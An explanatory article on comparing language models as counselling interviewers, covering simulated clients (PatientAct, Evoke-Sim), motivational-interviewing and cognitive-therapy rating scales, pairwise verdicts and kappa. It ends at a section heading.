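# Comparing language models as clinical interviewers with simulated clients and pairwise judgements

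## What is being compared, and how interviewing skill is judged in clinicians

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce replies in conversation. Many people now talk to language models about their health and personal problems, so developers and clinicians want to know which models are better at clinical or counselling interviews. One way to find out is to have two models each interview the same client, played by another model, and ask a rater which interview was better.

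In an invented example, researchers write a profile of a client who is unsure about quitting smoking. She is a 47-year-old bus driver who smokes a pack a day and comes because her doctor sent her. She once quit for a year and started again when her father died, but she mentions this only if someone asks about earlier attempts. A language model instructed to play her is the *simulated client*. Two *interviewer models* each interview her separately. One explains the risks of smoking and recommends nicotine patches by its third reply. The other asks how smoking fits into her day, and by the end she has told it about her year without cigarettes, her father's death and her daughter's refusal to ride in her car. A rater then reads both transcripts and gives a *verdict* that the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. The rater can be a language model (a *model rater*) or a clinician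 or trained counsellor (an *expert rater*).

Most raters would probably choose the interview that reached the subject of the father's death. To defend that choice, they would need an account of what a good interviewer does, and clinical training has several.

### What an interviewer has to do

Part of a clinical interviewer's work is getting information. In their paper on *CliniChat*, a system that generates and scores medical interviews, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) cite research in which physicians could reach the final diagnosis in 76% of cases from good history taking alone. They say a satisfactory interview often takes up to 40 exchanges. They adapted their criteria partly from the scoring sheets that medical schools use for students, with sixteen items on how much of the patient's history the interviewer obtained and eight on technique, such as mixing open with closed questions and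 avoiding leading ones. They also saw a fault in language models, whose style differs from a physician's, so they added rules on pacing: the interviewer should ask at most two questions at a time and keep its replies brief.

Counselling requires more than taking a complete history. The bus driver already knows that cigarettes are bad for her, and a fuller history will not make her quit. Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that uses open questions and reflections to draw out a client's own reasons for change, and its terms are useful for describing other styles too. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015) set out most of the terms below in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*. Both reflections in the table respond to the client's remark, "My daughter won't ride with me because the car stinks."

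| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | A question that yes, no or a single fact cannot answer | "How does smoking fit into your day?" |
| Simple reflection | A statement that returns what the client said and adds little or nothing | "She doesn't like the smell." |
| Complex reflection | A statement that adds substantial meaning or emphasis | "The smoking is costing you time with her." |
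| Change talk | The client's own words in favour of the change | "I'd like to climb the stairs without stopping." |
| Sustain talk | The client's own words in favour of leaving things as they are | "A cigarette is the only break I get." |

Whether a remark counts as change talk depends on the goal of the conversation, so a coder must know that goal before starting. "I need to quit" is change talk if the goal is to stop smoking, but not if the goal is only to reach a decision about smoking, because the client is arguing for one side rather than talking about deciding.

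Interviewers most often go wrong when clients are reluctant to change. A counsellor who argues against sustain talk invites more of it. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor acknowledges the reluctance, spends no more time on it than rapport requires, and moves the conversation back to the client's reasons for change. The decision stays with the client throughout, so the counsellor asks permission before giving advice or makes clear that the client is free to ignore it.

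These skills can conflict. An interviewer who asks only about the history of a problem gets the coding manual's lowest mark for encouraging change talk, but a physician making a diagnosis may need that history. Moyers and colleagues note that an interview with little change talk can still be empathic and clinically appropriate. Which transcript a rater prefers therefore depends on what the rater thinks the interview is for, and if a comparison doesn't state the purpose, each rater has to assume one.

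### Examinations with actors

Medical schools had to compare students' interviewing skills fairly long before language models existed. If one student interviews a talkative patient and another a silent one, their results reflect the patients as well as the students. The usual remedy is the *standardized patient*, an actor or trained layperson who plays the same case in the same way for every candidate. In the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in use since the 1970s, candidates move through timed stations. At each station they carry out one task, often an interview with a standardized patient, while an examiner fills in a checklist or rating form.

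Researchers use the same arrangement to test training. *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills* reports a randomized trial in the US Department of Veterans Affairs and the military in which clinicians interviewed human standardized patients. Two outside experts judged the recordings without knowing how a clinician had trained or whether a recording was made before or after training. A comparison of interviewer models has nearly the same design. The simulated client replaces the actor, the client profile replaces the actor's script, and the rater should not know which model produced which transcript.

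*Clinician motivational interviewing skills in 'simulated' and 'real-life' consultations differ* reports that veterinarians' skills differed between consultations with actors and real farm visits. Examiners who assess clinicians with actors therefore face the same difficulty as anyone who tests a model on a simulated client, because performance in simulation may not match performance with real people.

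### Coding motivational interviewing

The experts in the Veterans Affairs trial used the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) coding manual by Moyers and colleagues. A coder listens to a random 20-minute segment of a session and produces two kinds of result.

Coders give four global scores, each recording an overall impression on a scale from 1 to 5: cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk, partnership and empathy. The coder starts from 3 and moves up or down. Empathy here means only the clinician's effort to understand the client's point of view, so warmth or sympathy does not raise the score.

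Behaviour counts record how often the interviewer does certain things, such as asking questions, making simple or complex reflections, trying to persuade, confronting, and stressing the client's freedom to choose. The coder splits each turn into complete thoughts and gives each thought at most one code. "You are worried about your drinking; has this been a problem before?" counts as one reflection and one question. Two ratios summarise the counts: reflections per question, and complex reflections as a share of all reflections. An interviewer who makes 12 simple and 8 complex reflections and asks 10 questions has 20 reflections to 10 questions, or 2:1, which meets the manual's threshold for "good". The complex share is 8 out of 20, or 40%, which is only "fair" because "good" begins at 50%. Moyers and colleagues based these thresholds on expert opinion and had no data on typical clinicians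 to support them.

Some of the counting rules fit language models badly. The coder records only one question per turn, however many the interviewer asks. A model that ends every reply with four questions would therefore get the same tally as a model that asks one, though the client would surely notice the difference, and Chen and colleagues thought the habit worth its own rule. Version 4 of the MITI also doesn't distinguish open from closed questions. It doesn't code what the client says either, as CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, the manual's home page at the University of New Mexico, acknowledges. The longer Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) does. A MITI score reflects how hard the interviewer worked to bring out change talk, and coders should not mark an interviewer down because a client offered none.

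Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between sessions rather than from the raters or chance. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the scores carry no information about the sessions. In *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention*, two raters of a weight-loss programme reached 0.83 for simple reflections and 0.86 for giving information. They agreed less on global impressions, with 0.53 for empathy, 0.37 for collaboration and 0.34 for evocation, which means drawing out the client's own reasons. The sample was small, and the interval around the figure for evocation ran from −0.58 to 0.73. There were also exceptions to the pattern, as the raters reached only 0.53 on open questions but 0.83 on the global score for direction. Still,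 it is easier to agree that a reflection occurred than to agree on how collaborative an hour of conversation was, and deciding which interview was better is the harder kind of judgement.

### Scoring cognitive therapy

Cognitive therapy, in which therapist and patient examine the thoughts that keep a problem going, has its own rating scale, which Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck wrote in 1980. The Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) contains the form and their manual. Raters score eleven items from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66. Six items cover general skill: setting an agenda, asking for feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and pacing. The other five cover the therapy itself, from the choice of strategy to homework. The form describes the performance that earns each even-numbered score. On guided discovery, for instance, a therapist who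 lectures or cross-examines gets 0, and one who skilfully helps patients draw their own conclusions gets 6. Raters should also allow for how difficult the patient seems, which is unnecessary when two interviewers face the same client.

A total score of 40 has served as the benchmark for competence, and it is a demanding one. Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Structure of Competence*, analysed 1,264 scored sessions by 413 therapists in a community training programme and found an average of 31. The average rose from about 20 before training to about 39 six months after it.

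Only 12% of the variation in total scores was between therapists, and the rest was between sessions by the same therapist. Some of the variation between sessions reflects progress during training, and some must be rater error, but it is still risky to judge any interviewer by one conversation.

The original CTRS study of 1986 reported a reliability coefficient of 0.59. Goldberg and colleagues also cite 0.84 from the programme that supplied their data, where raters had to match reference scores on five recordings before they began and then met regularly to discuss their marks. This calibration seems to explain much of the difference. Roth, Myles-Hooton and Branson (2019), in *Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools*, had six experienced clinical psychologists independently score 25 recorded sessions on a revised version of the scale. All six taught on the same course,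 had used the scale there for years and met annually to keep their scoring consistent. Their coefficient was 0.42, or 0.52 without the rater who disagreed most with the others. Roth and colleagues also describe a trial in which raters working together reached 0.94, but the coefficient fell to 0.47 when an equally expert outsider joined them. Across 20 studies in an earlier review, coefficients ranged from 0.40 to 0.98, with a median of 0.65.

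The psychologists had to explain their marks, so the reasons for their disagreements are on record. When a therapist used a skill well at one point and badly at another, some raters averaged the two while others went by the best or the worst moment. When a therapist set up a technique properly but applied it to a side issue, some raters rewarded the technique and others penalised the choice of issue. Sometimes one rater noticed an important theme that the rest had missed. Careful raters can disagree in all these ways, and a rater who has to give a single verdict on two transcripts will face the same problems.

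Young and Beck named two further problems in their manual. The more serious is the halo effect, in which a rater who likes a therapist tends to mark everything high. Raters also interpret the numbers in their own way, so a severe rater gives 1 for a session that is merely unsatisfactory and a generous one gives a therapist 5 for trying hard.

### Comparing and scoring

Everything described so far is *pointwise scoring*, in which a rater scores one interview on a scale without seeing another. Language models can also be the raters. In *Assessing Motivational Interviewing Sessions with AI-Generated Patient Simulations*, Yosef, Zisquit and colleagues (2024) had language models fill in questionnaires meant for human patients, and the ratings separated three levels of therapist expertise. In *pairwise comparison*, a rater judges two transcripts against each other, either overall or separately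 on dimensions such as empathy and exploration. With many verdicts, the Bradley–Terry model can convert wins and losses into a strength rating for each interviewer.

In psychometrics, the case for comparing things goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. People are better at telling which of two things has more of some quality than at placing each on an absolute scale, because each person has a different scale in mind. A severe rater might score two interviews 2 and 3 and a generous one might score them 4 and 5, but both would judge the second interview better.

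This argument rests on a distinction that Tinsley and Weiss drew in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*. Raters are reliable if they put counsellors in the same order, and they agree if they give them the same marks. A comparison records only the order. Ratings of counsellors' empathy offer some indirect support. In *Rate My Therapist*, the intraclass correlation on a seven-point scale was 0.60, and when the researchers reduced the scores to high or low, the kappa was 0.74. However, these are different statistics, and the coarser task was also easy because the high and low groups were far apart, with averages of 5.9 and 2.2. No one in the study compared two sessions side by side.

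Pairwise comparison also has a drawback. One interviewer wins even when both are poor, so the verdict doesn't show whether either interview was good. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) object in *TherapyGym* that preference verdicts are hard to interpret and cover the clinical dimensions poorly, and they scored interviewer models on the CTRS instead.

### Match rate and kappa

With verdicts in place of marks, the simplest measure of agreement is the *match rate*: the share of transcript pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that raters who flip coins would match half the time. *Kappa* corrects for this. If *p* is the match rate and *c* is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater chooses each verdict, then

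kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Correcting for chance can drastically lower the agreement score. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of interviews by models A and B, without ties, and agree on 80.

| | Each rater picks A half the time | Each rater picks A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 40 pairs | 80 pairs |
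| Both pick B | 40 pairs | 0 pairs |
| They differ | 20 pairs | 20 pairs |
| Match rate | 80% | 80% |
| Match rate expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

For the balanced raters, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for A plus the same for B, or 0.5, and kappa is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. For the lopsided raters, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa falls just below zero. This is because each lopsided rater picked B on ten pairs, but the table shows that they never picked it on the same pair.

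Kappa can be low even when raters are careful. If model A is much better than model B, careful raters will choose A nearly every time, so chance agreement will be high and a few disagreements will sharply lower kappa. Allowing ties can reduce chance agreement. If each rater uses the three verdicts equally often, chance agreement is only a third, and a match rate of 80% gives a kappa of 0.70. Readers need to know how often each rater chose each verdict to interpret either the match rate or kappa.

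## How a model is made to play the client, and how closely it resembles a real one

The simulated client produces half of every transcript. If it tells any interviewer its whole story right away, even very different interviewers will produce much the same interview, and a rater will have little basis for comparing them. The simplest simulated client is a language model with a client profile pasted into its instructions. These clients talk fluently and mostly stay in character, but they are far too easy to interview. Researchers have added to this basic design mainly to make them harder.

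### Writing the profile

*CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese test of counselling models, started from more than 1,500 published cases by practising counsellors. GPT-4o sorted each case under headings such as family background, life events, personality and current concerns. Two psychologists corrected the results, and the team kept 500 profiles covering a range of topics and personalities. *CALM-IT* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) started instead from Reddit posts about distress and matched each one to a real person's answers on a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress.

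Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) argue in *PATIENTACT* that earlier profiles described what clients think and feel but not why. A simulated client could say "I feel worthless" and then have nothing to add when the therapist asked where the feeling came from. Their system, PatientAct, therefore builds each profile on the 5Ps, a scheme clinicians use to write up a case. The entries here are invented for the bus driver.

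| Part of the formulation | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting problem | What is wrong now | She smokes a pack a day and gets out of breath on the stairs |
| Precipitating factors | Why she has come now | Her doctor sent her after a bad winter cough |
| Predisposing factors | What made her vulnerable | In her family, people who were upset went outside and smoked |
| Perpetuating factors | What keeps the problem going | A cigarette calms her, so she never finds out what else would |
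| Protective factors | What could help | She once went a year without smoking |

A second part of the profile covers the client's beliefs, triggers and coping habits, the emotions that come easily to them, and what they expect from a therapist. A language model writes all this from a short description of the situation, and another model call checks it for contradictions and sends it back if it finds any. Ten annotators with a background in psychology rated 40 such profiles 4.43 out of 5 for clinical plausibility.

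### Holding facts back

A model that has the whole profile in its instructions tends to use it, even when told to be guarded. PatientAct therefore limits the instructions to what a client would show at a first meeting, such as age, job, current complaint and manner towards the therapist. Everything else is kept in a separate memory, and a program releases items to the model one by one.

Each item in the memory has a disclosure level, a few topics that make it relevant, and a mark if the subject is uncomfortable. The program keeps a trust score for the client, which runs from 1 (refuses to engage) to 4 (fully open) and starts at 2.5. Suppose the bus driver's poor sleep has a level of 2 and her father's death a level of 3.5. If the interviewer asks early on how she sleeps, the program passes that fact to the model and she can talk about it. If the interviewer asks about her family, trust is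 too low for the program to pass on her father's death. The model receives only a notice that the conversation is approaching something the client isn't ready to discuss, so it can show her discomfort but can't reveal the reason.

After checking the memory, PatientAct works through the reply in steps:

1. It chooses the client's emotional reaction to the therapist's last remark from a list of seven, such as understood, challenged or scared, and an intensity.
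2. Given the reaction, the trust score and the client's habits of coping, it chooses one of eight behaviours, such as telling a story, exploring a feeling, asking for advice or resisting.
3. If the behaviour is resistance, it also chooses a form. The client may give very short answers, change the subject, retreat into analysis, turn hostile, or agree with everything while engaging with nothing.
4. It writes the reply.
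5. It updates the trust score by 0.25 or 0.5 in either direction, or leaves it alone.

Trust starts at 2.5, and the interviewer needs two large gains or four small ones before the bus driver can mention her father. An ordinary empathic remark doesn't raise it. Trust rises when the interviewer respects a refusal or accurately states something the client hadn't said, and it falls when the interviewer presses for disclosure, tries a technique too soon or sounds scripted. The client's attachment style affects how quickly trust changes, so an avoidant client warms slowly and an anxious one takes offence easily.

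These rules amount to a theory of good interviewing. The simulated client loses trust in a therapist who starts teaching techniques in the first ten minutes because the designers decided it should. They may well be right, but the results of any comparison that uses this client depend partly on their opinion.

In CALM-IT, the client likewise rates each therapist remark, updates its rapport, emotion, goal and readiness to change, and then picks an action such as disclosing or resisting. In one example, a client worried about unpredictable shifts begins frustrated and not considering change, with rapport at 0.03. By turn 44, rapport is 0.78, and the client is hopeful and preparing to take a small step.

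Wang and colleagues used written advice from experts instead of a running score. Ten psychologists chatted with the simulated clients and noted whatever seemed unlike a real client. The team turned these notes into about five principles per client. For example, one disagreeable and anxious client should stubbornly object to any suggestion at first and show signs of helplessness later. At every turn, a model turns the principles into yes-or-no questions, checks the draft reply against those that apply, and rewrites the reply if it fails.

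Two psychology professionals then talked with 50 of these clients, with and without the principles, and rated them on a seven-point scale. With the principles, authenticity rose from 5.85 to 6.25. The score for challenging the counsellor rose only from 3.83 to 4.08 and was the lowest of the six scores in both conditions.

### Ending the session

Most designs end the session after a fixed number of turns, which was 15 for PatientAct and 30, 50 or 100 for CALM-IT. Fixed lengths make two transcripts easy to compare, but the client never leaves early, whatever the interviewer does. The session can also continue after the client has run out of things to say. This happened in one session with ConsistentMI, an earlier simulator that Sabour and colleagues tested, and the last turns were thanks and goodbyes. A client that can leave needs rules for when to do so, and these rules matter a great deal.

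### What PatientAct gained, and who noticed

Sabour and colleagues compared PatientAct with three earlier simulators. Patient-Ψ puts a fixed profile based on cognitive therapy in the model's instructions. AnnaAgent uses a less detailed profile and adjusts the client's emotions during the session, and ConsistentMI tracks the client's readiness to change. All four simulators ran on GPT-4o and talked with the same therapist model in the same 40 clinical situations, half about depression and half about anxiety. Three annotators scored each of 80 conversations from 1 to 5 without knowing which simulator had produced it. GPT-5.4 scored all 160 conversations using the same guidelines.

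| Simulator | Resistance: humans / model | Disclosure pacing: humans / model | Realism: humans / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-Ψ | 3.02 / 2.98 | 3.65 / 4.60 | 3.52 / 3.60 |
| AnnaAgent | 3.08 / 2.92 | 3.50 / 4.05 | 3.37 / 3.23 |
| ConsistentMI | 3.15 / 3.83 | 3.05 / 3.33 | 2.83 / 3.17 |
| PatientAct | 3.82 / 3.25 | 4.15 / 4.42 | 4.15 / 3.85 |

Human annotators rated PatientAct above the best earlier simulator by 0.67 on the quality of resistance, 0.63 on realism and 0.50 on the pace of disclosure. Patient-Ψ came second on most dimensions even though nothing in it changes during the session, so a good profile alone seems to work better than a thin profile with components that change.

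The model rater agreed with the humans about realism but not about the other two columns, where it preferred ConsistentMI's resistance and Patient-Ψ's pacing. The disagreement was sharper when Sabour and colleagues removed parts of PatientAct to see what each contributed. Removing the steps that choose a reaction, a behaviour and a form of resistance raised the model rater's scores on all five dimensions and lowered the humans' scores on all five. A developer relying only on the model rater would have deleted a part that made the clients more lifelike. One possible reason is that GPT-5.4 belongs to the same family as GPT-4o and rates text more highly when it is close to that family's default style. The human ratings were also an imperfect standard, since the humans agreed only moderately with one another (0.41 to 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does).

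The other removals show what each part contributes. Disclosure pacing fell from 4.15 to 3.22 when every memory was available regardless of trust. Resistance fell from 3.82 to 2.78, the largest drop, when the whole profile went back into the instructions.

PatientAct's effect on comparisons between interviewers is less clear. The therapist in these sessions was gentle and was instructed not to teach, reassure or push, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the client responds to a clumsy interviewer. Sabour and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether more realistic clients improve the evaluation of therapist models.

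### Simulated patients on questionnaires

Each transcript can be rated realistic even if the simulated clients, taken together, resemble no real group of people. *The Average Patient* (2026) tests for this with symptom questionnaires, because simulated and real answers to them can be compared directly. The main one is the PHQ-9, which asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A total of 9 can mean that someone has three symptoms nearly every day and no others, or has all nine occasionally. The study compared simulated clients with real people only at equal totals, so differences in severity could not explain the results.

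The real answers came from 41,714 adults in a US health survey, and the simulated ones from 17 models, each prompted with one line saying how depressed the simulated person was. At total scores from 15 to 24, real people chose "not at all" for 10–15% of their answers, and the models for at most 4.5%. The models reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 99% of responses, whereas 47–62% of real people with the same scores did. Two real people's responses differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two responses from the same model. Across nine sets of human data on seven kinds of symptoms, this ratio ranged from 1.5 to 11.

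The proposed explanation is that a model answers each question at the level typical of the condition and severity it has been given. If "moderate" means 2 on every question, the total will be 9 × 2 = 18, and if "severe" means 3, it will be 27. The models' median totals were 17 and 25, respectively. If "mild" means 1, the total will be 9, but the median was 12, which is above the mild range of 5 to 9.

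A second part of the argument uses information theory to limit how varied simulated patients can be. If Π is the description given to the model and X its set of answers, with X₁, X₂ and so on for the single questions, then

H(X) ≤ H(Π) + Σ H(Xₖ | Π)

Here H is entropy, a measure in bits of how varied something is, and the sum is over the questions. The answers can vary only because the descriptions vary or because the model answers the same description differently each time. A description that names one of four severities contributes at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The models' randomness adds little, since their answers averaged 0.29 to 0.73 bits per question, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people.

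Longer descriptions make the simulated clients' answers more varied, but still much less varied than real people's. Given 400 different client descriptions from a published simulator, enough for every client to answer differently, the models produced only 43–68% distinct answer patterns, compared with 97–98% for real people with the same totals. In a test of ways to increase variety in seven models, the median variety was 16% of the real level with a one-line description, 23% with a biography added, about 40% with published client descriptions, and 48% with five real answer sheets as examples. Larger models were not reliably more varied.

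Models playing a patient rule out symptoms far less often than people who fake an injury. The study compares the models with students who, in an experiment, pretended to have been injured in order to get a tuition deduction. Those students chose "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores, while models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often. People who are faking evidently know that patients don't have every symptom.

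### Simulated patients in conversation

Clients can answer more freely in an interview than on a questionnaire. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations about depression with human ones, using client profiles taken from the human conversations. It tested seven models in each of two simulators, Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh. Wang and colleagues adapted their method of checking principles from Roleplay-doh.

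Human clients wrote 18 words per message on average, while simulated clients wrote between 64 and 319, depending on the model and simulator. The simulated clients also improved much faster. Hoang and colleagues had a model label whether the client in each message was stuck in the problem, starting to reflect on it, or showing real change. More than 40% of human clients were still stuck throughout the first 16 turns, while most simulated clients had moved past this stage by about the third. The simulated clients' mood also went from uniformly negative to positive within a few turns. At any turn, 30–50% of human clients wrote something emotionally neutral, but simulated clients almost never did.

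The choice of simulator generally mattered more than the choice of model. Patient-Ψ running on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters matched the human conversations most closely, and did better than it did on the 70-billion version. Hoang and colleagues suspect that stronger models are too coherent and self-aware, so their clients sound a bit like therapists. Twenty mental health professionals broadly confirmed the ranking. When they compared two conversations by simulated clients with the same profile, the majority chose the one from the higher-ranked simulator 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. This was a fairly easy test, because the two simulators were always at least four places apart in the ranking. The human conversations are also an imperfect reference, because they were acted or crowdsourced, and real therapy clients may well talk differently.

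These studies and the complaints that led to PatientAct describe the same kind of simulated client. It goes along with whatever the therapist proposes, tells its secrets early, feels better by the fourth turn and resembles every other client with its diagnosis. Much of this is to be expected from a model trained to be a helpful assistant. A good assistant answers questions fully, accepts reasonable suggestions and works towards a solution, while a reluctant client does none of these. Safety training also makes models less able to imitate depressed speech.

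### Evoke-Sim: three counsellors and two kinds of client

In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these faults affect a comparison of interviewers. They kept the profiles and the counsellors the same and changed only how the simulated client worked.

The 83 profiles came from conversations between real smokers and a counselling chatbot. Each lists the person's background, motivations for quitting, barriers against it and next steps they might consider. The *profile-only* client has all of this in its instructions from the start. The staged client, Evoke-Sim, starts with the background alone and goes through three stages in a fixed order:

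1. The counsellor has to bring out both sides of the client's ambivalence, meaning at least one motivation and one barrier. If this takes more than ten client turns, the client leaves.
2. The counsellor has to strengthen the client's change talk. The program looks at the client's last ten remarks and subtracts those against quitting from those in favour. Five in favour, two against and three neutral make a score of 3, which is enough to move on.
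3. The client will now discuss next steps. The session reaches its goal if the client commits to change after discussing at least one.

The client reveals at most one new item per turn, and only if the counsellor asks for that kind of item. Asking for three kinds at once gets nothing. If the counsellor asks for a plan or a promise during the first two stages, the client refuses, and it ends the conversation after three such refusals. It also leaves if its remarks against quitting outnumber those in favour by more than a limit, which depends on how ready the real smoker was to quit. If the counsellor tries to persuade or confront the client, it expresses dismay and then either refuses to answer or defends its smoking.

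Three counsellor systems each talked to both kinds of client. MINA is designed to do motivational interviewing badly, with instructions to be persuasive and confrontational. MIBot is the chatbot that the real smokers had talked to, and its instructions emphasise reflection and patience. MI-Evoke has MIBot's instructions plus a module that picks a strategy for each turn. With 83 profiles, there were 498 conversations. GPT-5.2 played every part and gave each session the four MITI global scores.

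| Client | Counsellor | Share reaching the goal | Average turns | MITI global score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-only | MINA | 0.89 | 26.5 | 2.19 |
| Profile-only | MIBot | 0.94 | 28.5 | 4.70 |
| Profile-only | MI-Evoke | 1.00 | 18.1 | 4.44 |
| Staged | MINA | 0.00 | 18.6 | 1.05 |
| Staged | MIBot | 0.23 | 33.5 | 3.81 |
| Staged | MI-Evoke | 0.99 | 18.5 | 4.37 |

Profile-only clients committed to change in 89% of their sessions with a deliberately bad counsellor. This result would have made all three systems look excellent. With staged clients, the same systems scored 0.00, 0.23 and 0.99.

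The separation at both ends is less impressive than it looks. MINA's zero follows almost directly from the rules, because the counsellor was told to persuade and the client was told to refuse persuasion. MI-Evoke had an unfair advantage because, before each reply, it could see the client's current stage and change score, and the label on the client's latest remark. MIBot had no such help and almost never persuaded or confronted anyone, so its fall from 0.94 to 0.23 is the most informative result in the table.

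The MITI scores, however, separated MINA from the other two systems even with profile-only clients, so a rater who looks at how a counsellor behaves can still detect some differences when the client is easy. But MIBot was ahead with profile-only clients and MI-Evoke was ahead with staged ones, so a verdict between these two could depend on how the client was programmed.

### Why easy clients shrink differences

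An invented calculation shows the basic effect. Suppose a client has ten facts worth learning, and that a good interviewer obtains 80% of whatever the client holds back while a weak one obtains 30%. If the client holds back all ten, the good interviewer learns 8 and the weak one learns 3. If the client volunteers eight of them to everybody, the totals are 9.6 and 8.6. The interviewers are exactly as skilled as before, but the difference has shrunk from 5 facts to 1. In general it is

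*h* × (*a* − *b*)

where *h* is the number of facts held back and *a* and *b* are the shares that the two interviewers obtain.

This kind of fault affects both interviewers by the same rule, so it makes them hard to tell apart but doesn't rank the wrong one first. If it shrinks the difference between them to one fifth and chance variation between sessions stays the same, detecting that difference takes about 25 times as many transcript pairs.

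The clients' long replies probably belong in the same category, since both interviewers receive them, and so do some of the clients' inventions. Zhu and colleagues found that in sessions with MIBot, profile-only clients stated facts from outside their profile in 55% of their turns and staged clients in 47%, compared with 7% for the real smokers. The smokers' figure is biased low because their profiles came from the same conversations. Two interviewers whose clients share a profile are therefore talking to partly different people. If the inventions are random, this only adds noise to the comparison.

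### When easy clients favour a style

A compliant simulated client skews the comparison more when its compliance helps one way of interviewing more than another. For example, one interviewer was quick to recommend nicotine patches to the bus driver. A real smoker who came only because her doctor sent her would probably argue or go quiet, but a compliant client thanks the interviewer and agrees to try them. The session has a problem, a solution and a willing client, with plenty of time left to work out the details. The other interviewer spends the same time on how smoking fits into her day, which the compliant client didn't need in order to agree. A rater who looks for progress could easily prefer the interviewer that recommended patches.

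Evoke-Sim's results show signs of this. Compared with the staged client, compliance raised the share of sessions that reached the goal by 0.89 for MINA, 0.71 for MIBot and only 0.01 for MI-Evoke. The easy client gave more help to counsellors that did less to earn the client's commitment. The effect also appeared in the MITI scores. MINA scored 3.94 on cultivating change talk with profile-only clients and 1.06 with staged ones. This scale is supposed to reflect the counsellor's effort, but the easy clients produced change talk whatever MINA did, and the model rater seems to have credited MINA for it.

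A compliant simulated client can also make a good interviewing style look better than a more effective one. With staged clients, MIBot brought out 90% of the barriers against quitting but only 32% of the motivations, while MI-Evoke brought out about half of each. MIBot reflects a lot and follows the client, which works well if the client is already heading towards change, as the profile-only clients were. A reluctant client treated this way will go on explaining why smoking is hard to give up. This may be why MIBot lost its lead, although MI-Evoke's view of the client's state surely helped as well.

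A comparison can also be biased if the simulated clients are too similar. Wang and colleagues found that counselling models did worse with clients who were disagreeable, closed to new ideas, poorly organised or emotionally unstable. Psychologists who read the low-scoring sessions saw models push tasks on clients who felt that trying was futile, and repeatedly tell highly anxious clients to calm down. If all the clients were cheerful and cooperative, neither habit would show, and an interviewer model with both could beat one that adapts to the client.

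Researchers can find out which kind of fault a simulated client has by running the same interviewers against two client designs. If the differences between interviewers all shrink or grow but their ranking stays the same, the fault mostly reduces precision. If the ranking changes, at least one of the clients gives an advantage to a particular interviewing style.

### Whether the client has to be lifelike

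One can reasonably reply that a simulated client, like a standardized patient, doesn't have to be typical to be useful for comparing interviewers. If two interviewers meet the same simulated client, its oddities affect them both, so the better interviewer should still win the comparison.

A simulated client can be perfectly standardized and still not show whether an interviewer is good or bad. In *The Average Patient*, simulated patients went through a scripted interview, and a second model filled in the PHQ-9 from the transcript. Patients given a real person's symptom profile lacked 18.8% of the eight symptoms scored. The assessment matched their profiles on 96–98% of symptoms, whereas reporting every symptom as present would have matched 81%. Patients given only a severity level lacked at most 0.3% of the symptoms, so an accurate assessor and one that reported every symptom as present would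 get practically the same score, however many interviews anyone ran.

MIBot and MI-Evoke pose another problem for the reply. Both met the same 83 clients in each condition, so the test was equally standardized for both, but which one scored higher on the MITI still depended on the client's design.

Still, the reply is right that overall realism is the wrong target. Evoke-Sim's client is unconvincing as a smoker because it speaks in single sentences, invents facts in nearly half its turns and moves mechanically through its stages. Yet it separated the three counsellors far better than the profile-only client did, because what it said depended on what they did. No one has shown that PatientAct's extra realism leads to better rankings of interviewers. The client has to be lifelike in how it reacts to the skills under comparison. For a comparison of how well interviewers recognise symptoms, it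 needs to lack some symptoms; for a comparison of how they handle reluctance, it needs to be reluctant and to soften for the reasons real people do.

That last condition is the hardest to check. A simulated client could separate interviewers clearly even if it rewarded something irrelevant, such as questions about the weather. Evoke-Sim's rules come from the theory of motivational interviewing and from experts in it, so its rankings show which counsellor best fits that theory. Zhu and colleagues say further studies are needed to establish whether success with their clients predicts success with human ones. The direct test would be to have the same interviewer models talk to real people and see whether they rank in the same order.

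Real data can restore some of the lost variety. When *The Average Patient* gave models real people's symptom profiles to put into words, the interviews recovered half to two thirds of the variety in the profiles.

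## Running paired sessions and reaching a verdict

In *ESC-Judge*, Madani and Srihari (2025) compared GPT-4o-mini and two small Llama models on emotional support, in which a person in distress talks to a sympathetic listener. They automated the whole comparison, from writing the client profiles to adding up the verdicts. Newer models have long since overtaken all three, so the study now matters for its method rather than for which model won.

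### Nine dimensions from a textbook

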